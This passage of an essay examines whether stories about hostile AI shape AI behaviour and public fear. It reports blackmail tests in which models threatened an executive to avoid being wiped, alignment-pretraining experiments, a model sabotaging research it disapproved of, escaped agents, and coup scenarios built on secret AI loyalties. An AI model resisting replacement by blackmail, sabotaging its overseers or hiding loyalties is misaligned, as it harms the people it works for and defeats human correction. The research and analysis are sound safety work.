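To find out whether stories cause the fear, researchers would have to control what people watch over time, perhaps by randomly assigning volunteers to months of films with hostile machines, films with friendly machines, or equally dark films with no machines. The third group matters because grim films might make people gloomier about everything. Researchers would need to ask participants the same questions before the films, immediately afterwards and perhaps six months later, and they would need thousands of participants to detect shifts of two or three points.

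Even this would miss the effect of growing up with such stories, because researchers can't randomly assign children to hear them or not. As a partial substitute, when a popular film about AI opens in some countries months before others, pollsters could compare how opinion changes in each.

Testing whether the fear is Western requires a different kind of evidence. Pollsters would have to ask representative samples in many countries how likely machines are to turn on people, separately from questions about jobs, privacy and misinformation, and check that the questions mean the same thing in each language. They would also need to know what people in each country watch, since many Japanese viewers have seen the *Terminator* films and many Americans grew up with Japanese cartoons. If stories are responsible, fear of a revolt should correlate more strongly with viewing figures than with trust in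 government, and the volunteers who watched hostile machines should still be more afraid of a revolt six months later.

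## Whether AI systems learn human faults and villain roles from human writing

Several groups have now run experiments to see whether what people write about AI changes how AI behaves. They can do this because researchers choose the text a language model trains on, whereas they cannot randomly assign children to grow up with or without stories about hostile machines.

The results matter for the projection argument of Pinker, Zador and LeCun, who hold that AI systems have no inborn urge to dominate or survive because they never went through natural selection. But a language model learns by predicting what people have written, and natural selection did shape people. Their writing expresses ambition, jealousy and fear of death, and it includes stories about HAL and Skynet. From this writing, a model might learn human motives, the stock role of the machine that turns on its makers, or both.

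If models do learn the villain's role, the debunking argument is also somewhat weaker. The calculation that left a 10% belief at 10% assumed that dark stories would be just as common if AI were safe. But if dark stories make AI systems slightly worse, dangerous AI would be slightly more common in worlds full of such stories, and the stories would be weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew attention to this possibility in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), posted under the name TurnTrout. Researchers now call it self-fulfilling misalignment. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he calls it still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

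### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, teaches it to predict text. Developers split an enormous collection of documents, mostly written by people, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. After training on hundreds of billions of tokens, the model can continue almost any kind of writing.

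Predicting stories and conversations well requires some grasp of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants.

Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers format text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and train the model on examples of good replies. They also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that scores well on a set of tasks. Some developers add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training, in which the model trains on documents that look like ordinary web text but that the developers wrote or chose for their content.

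Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters that the model learned to write during pretraining. This view makes some odd behaviour easier to understand. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Developers are unlikely to have rewarded either behaviour on purpose, but a person might say such things. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

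Fictional machines also influence what models write. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and began its private reasoning for it with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in discussions of AI takeover. Developers have no reason to reward an interest in paperclips, so the idea almost certainly came from pretraining. But the researchers had supplied the premise that the model had a secret goal. The test shows which villain the model most readily portrays, and the model could portray a villain without sharing its goals.

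### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models did more than write a villain's lines. Each of 16 models from several developers played Alex, an AI that oversaw email at an invented company. In the main version, Alex was told to serve American interests above all. The model could learn from the emails that the company was turning away from that goal. It could also learn that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to wipe Alex at five o'clock that day and install a system with a more global outlook.

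The researchers wrote the scenario to leave the model few honest ways to stop the wipe. Colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, and the chief executive and the board could not be reached. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 96 of 100 runs, though nobody had told it to. In one message, it threatened to tell his wife and superiors about the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

Anthropic then tested a version in which Alex had no particular goal and, according to the emails, the new system had the same priorities but performed better.

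| Model | Blackmail with a conflicting goal and a threat of replacement | Blackmail with the threat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |

Instrumental convergence predicts a fall of this kind, because a system with no goal to protect has less reason to resist replacement. The prediction fits GPT-4.1's results well but Claude Opus 4's badly. Some models that still blackmailed Johnson wrote in their reasoning that self-preservation was critical, as a frightened person or a computer in a film might. Others questioned whether the new system really shared their priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of motives and could not say how much each contributed.

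When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. They had also revised the scenario repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave, so the percentages don't measure how often an AI would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. At the time, Anthropic knew of no real case.

The models may have recognised a far-fetched thriller and played along. To check, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested. If it had been playing along, it should have blackmailed him more often when it said it was being tested, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

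### Anthropic's explanation

Almost a year later, Anthropic's researchers considered three possible causes of the blackmail. Training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Training on other tasks, such as coding, might have had bad side effects. Or safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model behaved as pretraining had led it to expect an AI to behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame the gaps. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversation, with no practice in using tools such as an email account. Further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour in their experiments, which would be surprising if rewards had caused it.

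Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name in a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved significantly worse when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The researchers think the model treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. They suggest that under another name, it drifts from the character shaped by safety training and portrays the kind of AI that usually appears in such stories. They consider science fiction the most likely source of its expectations about how such an AI behaves.

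If AI systems learn villain roles from human writing, training them on better stories should help. Researchers trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, along with documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the principles and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. Many of them showed an AI handling ordinary difficult conversations, for instance by setting boundaries or staying calm. In a separate experiment, the improvement in behaviour from training on documents about the constitution persisted after further reinforcement learning.

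Explaining the reasons for good behaviour also worked better than only demonstrating it. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a far smaller set of conversations reduced misbehaviour at least as much. In these, a user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice.

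This is good evidence that what a model trains on, including fiction, can change what it does in an unfamiliar situation, but weaker evidence about where the blackmail came from. Good stories might improve a model whether it learned to blackmail from bad stories, from human blackmailers or from something else. The effect of the name shows that Claude's good behaviour was partly tied to the character called Claude, but it doesn't show where the worse character came from.

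The public explanation was firmer than the research. Anthropic said on X that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). The Next Web put it more simply in the headline *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

### Changing what a model trains on

To test whether writing about AI causes misbehaviour, researchers have to change only that writing. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

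The researchers trained four versions of a model. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out documents that discussed AI or that mentioned intelligent non-human beings, such as HAL, in a negative way. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and they replaced those documents by repeating others. The last two versions used ordinary text plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the data. For one version, these documents showed AIs misbehaving, and for the other, they showed AIs behaving well when a lot was at stake.

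The researchers then gave the models 4,174 multiple-choice questions, each with one good action and one bad one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The bad action was always one that instrumental convergence favours, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety and were used to test whether the effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

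| What the model trained on | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, unseen questions | Bad choices, matched questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text with writing about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

In the last column, the prompt described the models as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. The benefit of the good examples extended to unseen questions and lasted through post-training. Filtering also helped in all three columns, but much less than the good examples did. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model needs to see an AI consider a bad action and reject it, and that a model that has read very little about the subject cannot have learned this.

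The results for the bad examples are harder to interpret. These examples raised the rate only slightly, made no difference on unseen questions, and left the model better behaved than the ordinary one after post-training. The researchers think early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. Timing seems to matter, though, because adding the bad examples only during the final 1% of base training raised the rate on matched questions to 74%, and it was still 43% after post-training.

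The ordinary model picked the bad action 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choice, so it looks more like a model with no strong tendency either way than one that has learned to be a villain. Tice and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to act as agents, so the questions measured only what a model would choose in its answers. Pretraining was too expensive for them to repeat each run and see how much the results varied by chance.

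### Whether the novelists are to blame

Tice and colleagues show that writing about AI affects a model's choices, but not that fiction does, because their filter removed research papers, news and technical discussion along with the novels. Some other evidence points to AI researchers' own writing as an influence. Transformer reports that, during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from published transcripts of an Anthropic experiment. The transcripts were research records, although the behaviour in them was prompted by an invented scenario.

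Tice and colleagues also tried to improve a model's behavior using only stories. One set was out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a loyal AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. These worked much less well than short documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, perhaps because most of a novel is plot and scenery. Wicked robots in fiction may therefore have little effect too. However, stories did help in Anthropic's experiments, which used larger models and stories about how an AI reasons.

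AI systems may learn harmful behavior from stories that contain no AI. Novels and court reports, for example, describe plenty of blackmail committed by humans. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 short stories about people asking other people for advice. In 100 of them, the helper gave good advice until the other person was rude, and then gave subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. Without the 100 stories, the rate for insulting users was about 1%.

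In further experiments, the assistant picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it, such as helpful and polite ones, than from dismissive ones. It was also more influenced by characters from elite universities than by otherwise identical characters from less prestigious ones. If this holds for pretraining, a resentful human secretary might influence an AI assistant more than the Terminator does. However, the experiments used a concentrated set of stories late in training, so they are weak evidence of how much one such character matters among billions of documents.

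A model that harms people who insult it is behaving like Frankenstein's creature, who said that misery had made him a fiend. Marks and colleagues worry that a model might portray an assistant as resentful if the assistant believes it has been mistreated, and that the assistant might then sabotage its developer, whether or not it feels anything. In that case, the human motives that Pinker thinks people wrongly attribute to machines could affect what a machine does.

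### Goals and rewards

A rival explanation is that the misbehaviour comes from a system's goals and from what training rewards. A science fiction writer who reads Transformer argues that fictional and real AIs behave badly for the same reason, instrumental convergence. If so, an AI trained on nothing about HAL could still resist being switched off.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that training rewards shape AI behavior more than stories about dangerous AI do. The group, which published a widely read scenario of AI catastrophe, wrote it when Claude 4 was current. It argues that Claude behaves mostly like the assistant it was trained to be, and shares its developer's concern for animal welfare, which most people who write on the internet do not. The group expects training on hard tasks with checkable answers to matter more as developers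 do more of it, and to teach models to value success above the rules. It considers its own scenario, as one more story about AI, "a drop in the ocean".

The incidents of 2026 fit this account better than they fit the stories. Agents that broke out of closed environments to finish tests, or uploaded a file so they could cite it, were doing what might score well, not following a well-known film plot. However, the notes in which an OpenAI model declared itself its user's equal sound more like a story.

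Experiments with larger models give the rival account further support. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes researchers using documents written by Tice and colleagues to train a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One copy was trained on the documents about good AIs, one on those about misbehaving AIs and one on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning problems, without safety training. On multiple-choice questions, the models still differed in the expected order, but by less. In realistic tests of agents, they did not differ on average.

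In some conversations, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make a model more alert to the subject. In the blackmail test, however, the good examples helped more, and reinforcement learning brought no steady improvement. The documents therefore had their clearest effect on blackmail, the behaviour that prompted the theory.

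The two accounts may each be right about different situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on identical conversations in which the assistant stated preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one model had trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first model went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations did not explain the preferences, so each model applied the explanation from its earlier documents.

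When later training settles a question, it usually overrides what a model learned earlier. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models choose crews for trading ships. They first trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter when asked. A model trained on admirable stories could therefore describe itself admirably and behave otherwise, if later training rewards other behaviour.

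Rewards can also improve behaviour. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of tests, including some in areas not used in training.

To separate these accounts, an experiment would have to vary both the training text and the rewards. Researchers could pretrain four models: one on ordinary text, and three on the same text with something removed, either fiction about hostile AI, factual and technical writing about AI, or an equal amount of unrelated writing. The last would show whether removing text has an effect regardless of its subject. They would then make two copies of each model and train one on tasks whose scoring it could cheat and the other on the same tasks with the scoring fixed. They would give all eight models the blackmail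 test, with and without a goal to protect, and long tasks with barriers.

If science fiction causes the blackmail, the models that trained without it should blackmail less, regardless of how they were rewarded. If rewards are the cause, the copies that could cheat should misbehave more, whether or not they trained on science fiction. If any capable system with a goal will protect itself, blackmail should appear mainly when the models have a goal, even in those that never trained on a story about a rebellious machine. Each of the small models that Tice and colleagues pretrained took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip. A model able to act as an agent would need far more, so probably only a large developer could afford the whole experiment.

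## Whether the danger is the machine or the people who control it

Training a capable model costs so much that a handful of companies decide how the most advanced AI systems behave. Some critics think the danger lies with the people who own and command the machines. Norbert Wiener expressed this view in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he wrote that the danger to society came "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it". He also used the story of King Midas to explain how a machine might take a request too literally.

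Wiener was answering a French friar, Father Dubarle, who had reviewed his earlier book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in 1948. Dubarle imagined a machine for governing that would gather information on markets and public opinion, predict how people would behave, and make the state the best-informed player in every human contest. The state could then offer everyone else a choice between "immediate ruin, or planned co-operation". Wiener thought such a machine far too crude to take power by itself. He feared that one person or group would use it to control the rest, or that political leaders would come to treat people mechanically even without a machine.

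Wiener was just as suspicious of factory owners. He wrote that an automatic machine is "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", so anyone who competes with it must accept the economic conditions of a slave. He expected mass unemployment, and saw nothing in industrial tradition to stop an owner from taking a quick profit and getting out before the crash.

The editor's introduction to Pinker's 2019 essay quotes Wiener's line about the machine with approval. But Wiener trusted the machine only because it was crude, with less than a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. In 1964 U.S. News & World Report asked him whether computers might someday get the upper hand over people. He said that danger "definitely" existed if people did not take a realistic attitude, and he blamed "intellectual laziness" about what they could safely leave to machines. His line is therefore weak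 support for the view that only people can be dangerous.

### The owner as villain

Film-makers told such stories before Wiener wrote. In Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), Joh Fredersen rules a city whose workers live underground. He has the inventor Rotwang give a robot the face of Maria, a woman the workers trust, to destroy her influence over them. Rotwang hates Fredersen, who married the woman he loved, and secretly gives the robot orders of his own. It incites the workers to wreck the machines, and their homes flood. The robot disobeys Fredersen because it is obeying Rotwang, its real master.

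In *The Master of the World*, a German film of 1934, a kindly manufacturer wants robots to do the dangerous work in mines, and a villain wants to conquer the world with them. Unlike Frankenstein, who harms people through haste and neglect, this villain means to do harm, and the machines help him by working properly. Even in *R.U.R.*, robot soldiers serving human governments kill civilians before any robot revolts.

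The argument that human ambition is the real threat requires fewer assumptions than the argument about runaway machines. It doesn't depend on AI systems seeking power, because plenty of people in history have sought it, and a perfectly obedient AI would be as useful to a tyrant as to anyone else. The projection argument fits this view well. Even if people are wrong to see a will to dominate in machines, some humans do have that will, and some of them may end up in charge of the machines. Chiang's worry about the power of a few technology companies is similar.

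Misuse, meaning deliberate harm done with AI, is already happening. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that someone had used its model to steal data on a large scale. Researchers also worry that AI could help people make biological weapons. Governments are tempted to use AI for surveillance and war. A secret police force has only so many officers to read letters and follow suspects, and AI removes much of that limit. Autonomous weapons could likewise make up for an army's shortage of willing soldiers.

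Power can become concentrated without a crime, as when a few people or organisations gain lasting dominance through their control of AI. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) describes Amodei's unease at how suddenly and accidentally this has happened in his industry. According to Fortune (2026), he has said that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing power, though he thinks this is very different from a future with only one or a few companies. Some legal scholars think the industry is already too concentrated, while others deny that it is a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several.

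### Coups without soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes in detail how a few people could use AI to seize political power. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Coups are rare in established democracies partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI systems could do all these jobs, people seeking power would not need to win anybody over.

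A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a plot needs 50 officers, each of whom has a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 agree is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about half of one percent. If machines take over all but five of the posts, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. These figures are only illustrative, and real officers watch one another, so they tend to join or refuse together. But the fewer people a plot needs, the fewer chances anyone has to stop it.

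Forethought describes three ways in which this could happen:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state is often commander-in-chief and can argue that military AI should obey him. In a crisis, an army might put such systems into service without settling whether they should follow the leader or the law when the two conflict.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could order its AI systems to make their successors loyal to him. Each generation would pass this on to the next until one of them was running military equipment. Rotwang's robot, which seems to serve Fredersen, is a simple version.
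- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the best systems for hacking, planning and weapons design to themselves. They might then take over an army's robots by hacking them, or build their own. Past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Forethought combines all three in an invented scenario. In 2030 the American government puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project, and he gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon. His AI adviser suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. Reeves is proud, like the makers in older stories, but his creation does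 exactly what he wants.

No one has staged such a coup, and the argument depends on AI becoming far more capable than the systems of 2025 and being used throughout government or the army. Researchers have trained models to hide their goals until the models can act on them, but Forethought judged in 2025 that building a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would be very hard because too many people would be involved. That protection weakens as AI takes over more of the work.

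### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without anyone plotting to take it and without any sudden jump in what AI can do.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because institutions need them. For over a century, around 60% of American national income has gone to pay for labour, and workers spend their wages on things they want, so companies compete to supply them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. People did not have to design this arrangement, and it may not last if machines can do the work.

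Competition would push companies and countries to take people out of decisions. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision would lose business to one that does not, and a country that keeps people in every military post might fall behind its rivals. Companies enriched by AI could then use their wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have little say in what the economy is for. In the worse one, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

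The best historical evidence of what happens when a state needs its people less comes from "rentier states", whose governments live on oil or similar income and depend little on taxes. Such governments can ignore their citizens more, while buying the loyalty of the elite and the army. But Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Retired people in many countries can't strike and pay little tax on wages, yet governments court them because they vote. These examples suggest that strong political rights can survive when a state needs people less, although in both the police, judges and officials are still human.

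*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that progress in AI will continue without interruption. If progress stalled while companies still needed many human workers, those workers would keep some of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they describe.

### How the dangers compare

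In the narrower sense, loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *Gradual Disempowerment* is also about losing control, but of governments and markets.

| Danger | Who acts | What goes wrong | Evidence so far | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Criminals, armies, governments | An AI helps someone who means harm | Real crimes | Models that refuse, limits on access, law enforcement |
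| AI-enabled coup | A leader or small group | Machines replace people who could have refused orders | Ordinary coups, and experiments with models that hide their goals | Audits for hidden loyalties, several suppliers, limits on who commands military AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | Many companies and states, with no common plan | Institutions no longer need people and stop serving them | Rentier states | Sharing out income, protecting people's say in decisions |
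| Loss of control | An AI system | People cannot correct or stop it | Agents that escaped test environments in 2026, and failures in experiments | Better training, testing, monitoring, slower development |

People who dismiss rogue AI as speculation often contrast it with the known dangers of human greed and tyranny. The contrast is fair for misuse, since AI-assisted crime is common and a machine takeover has never happened, but it is less fair for the extreme cases. By the end of 2026, AI agents had broken out of closed environments and attacked an outside company, but nobody had used AI to seize a country. People who warn of AI-enabled coups, like those who warn of loss of control, have to extrapolate from smaller events.

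The dangers also call for different work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many AI systems and no single defining event. Developers would have little to fix in any one system, so most remedies would have to come later, by changing how society uses AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

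### Remedies that work against each other

Strict central control helps protect against runaway systems. If a few well-guarded projects build the most powerful AI, inspectors can watch all of them and governments can stop a dangerous experiment. But a single project is also what Reeves needs. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary, and to protect any central project against a coup by its own leaders.

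The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters so that anyone can run or change it. No company or government can then keep the model to itself, but criminals can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. Amodei told Fortune that open models only partly solve the problem of concentrated power, since people still need computing power to run them. He wants rules that leave room for such models while addressing their particular risks.

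The design of military AI involves a similar conflict. To prevent a coup, Forethought would want the AI to judge whether an order is legal, and sometimes to refuse even when a commander insists. To prevent loss of control, people would want it to accept correction. The Gemini model that secretly sabotaged an experiment it disapproved of overruled its human managers on principle, and one would hope that a robot ordered to surround a parliament would also overrule its commanders on principle. Designers could try to let a machine refuse orders without letting it resist people, so that it may put down its weapon but not deceive or fight its commander. Even then, mistakenly refusing a legal order to fire on an invader could be dangerous.

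Some measures help with both dangers. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). These evaluators could check whether a model evades monitoring and whether an executive has made it loyal to himself. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, suggests that competitors examine one another's models before release, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body for the whole industry. Musk's proposal would spread the power to inspect among competitors, but they would all be large AI companies.

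### The subscribers' lawsuit

A slowdown would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but rival companies may have to agree on it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing, but each gains by racing whatever its rivals do, so they all race. Fortune (2026) reports experts' view that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that companies want a government-backed system to check that everyone follows the same rules.

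Companies that sell the same product face a similar dilemma over prices. They would all profit from charging more, but each can win customers by charging less. Antitrust law forbids them to agree on prices, deliberately keeping them in this dilemma because customers benefit. An agreement to slow down for safety therefore looks much like a cartel, and the difference is whether the public benefits.

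On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Hassabis voiced support the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California, proposing a nationwide class action for paying users. They argue that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). As evidence that the coordination had started earlier, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged the pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

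The subscribers do not deny that AI may be dangerous. They accept that a company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026) quotes their objection that the agreement "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, sees the companies' power as a cause of the loss of control, and said that AI could "kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

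Amodei had foreseen the difficulty. His essay asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Altman thought the companies need not wait for one. How much they agreed to is open to dispute. Hassabis said only that the essay's direction was correct and its "details need working through" (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). Amodei also said he did not mean halting training. The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and take it to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), but a judge refused the separation in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

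Government supervision would address the subscribers' complaint, but only if the government is willing to supervise. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". *China Daily* saw the proposal as a different kind of cartel and objected to a global safety framework that excluded China.

### Which danger the public fears more

American pollsters asked about people and machines separately that September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 adults. A majority worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use AI to harm others. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were nevertheless "much more worried" about people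 using AI to do harm.

These results support the view that the fear of AI is largely a fear of other people, but that fear does not replace fear of the machine itself. "Harm others" also covers everything from a phone scam to a war, so the answers show little about how many people fear a coup or the power of AI companies. Both polls followed weeks of news about escaped agents and calls for a slowdown, which may have raised all the figures.

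In another poll in October, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes one of them, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch. His greatest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned *Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody".

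### Distraction or a second danger

Some critics think that talk of rogue AI distracts people from AI companies. A story with a machine as the villain leaves out the people who built it and profit from it, and lawmakers who spend their time on the risk of extinction have less time for wages and monopolies. The Business Times notes that some people dismiss the warnings about rogue AI as a way for companies to advertise how capable their products are and to present themselves as the best people to look after the technology.

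The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a related argument from the political right, that fear of AI can serve regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. It compares this to drug companies designing an approval process for cheap generic medicines that is so costly nobody can complete it. Amodei has called for the federal government to have the power to block frontier models that fail independent tests, and the article predicts that such restrictions will fall on open models. Its argument does not depend on Amodei being insincere.

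The danger of capture is real, but a rule can protect both a company and the public. Drug approval favours large firms, and it also keeps some poisons off the market. The claim about distraction is harder to support. The warnings have drawn much hostile attention to the companies, including two resignations at Anthropic. One of the researchers who left, Jacob Coxon, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In the CBS poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, so one worry does not seem to have driven out the other, at least among the public. These polls don't show whether the same is true in Congress.

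A stronger reply is that the two dangers make each other worse. Anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and has got rid of the soldiers and officials who might have helped restrain it. Forethought considers a case in which the AI only pretends to be loyal, then takes power after the coup has succeeded for a while. Competition between people can also lead to loss of control, since a company or army that fears its rivals has less time to test what it builds. Čapek's governments buy robots to fight one another, so the robots already have guns when they stop taking orders.
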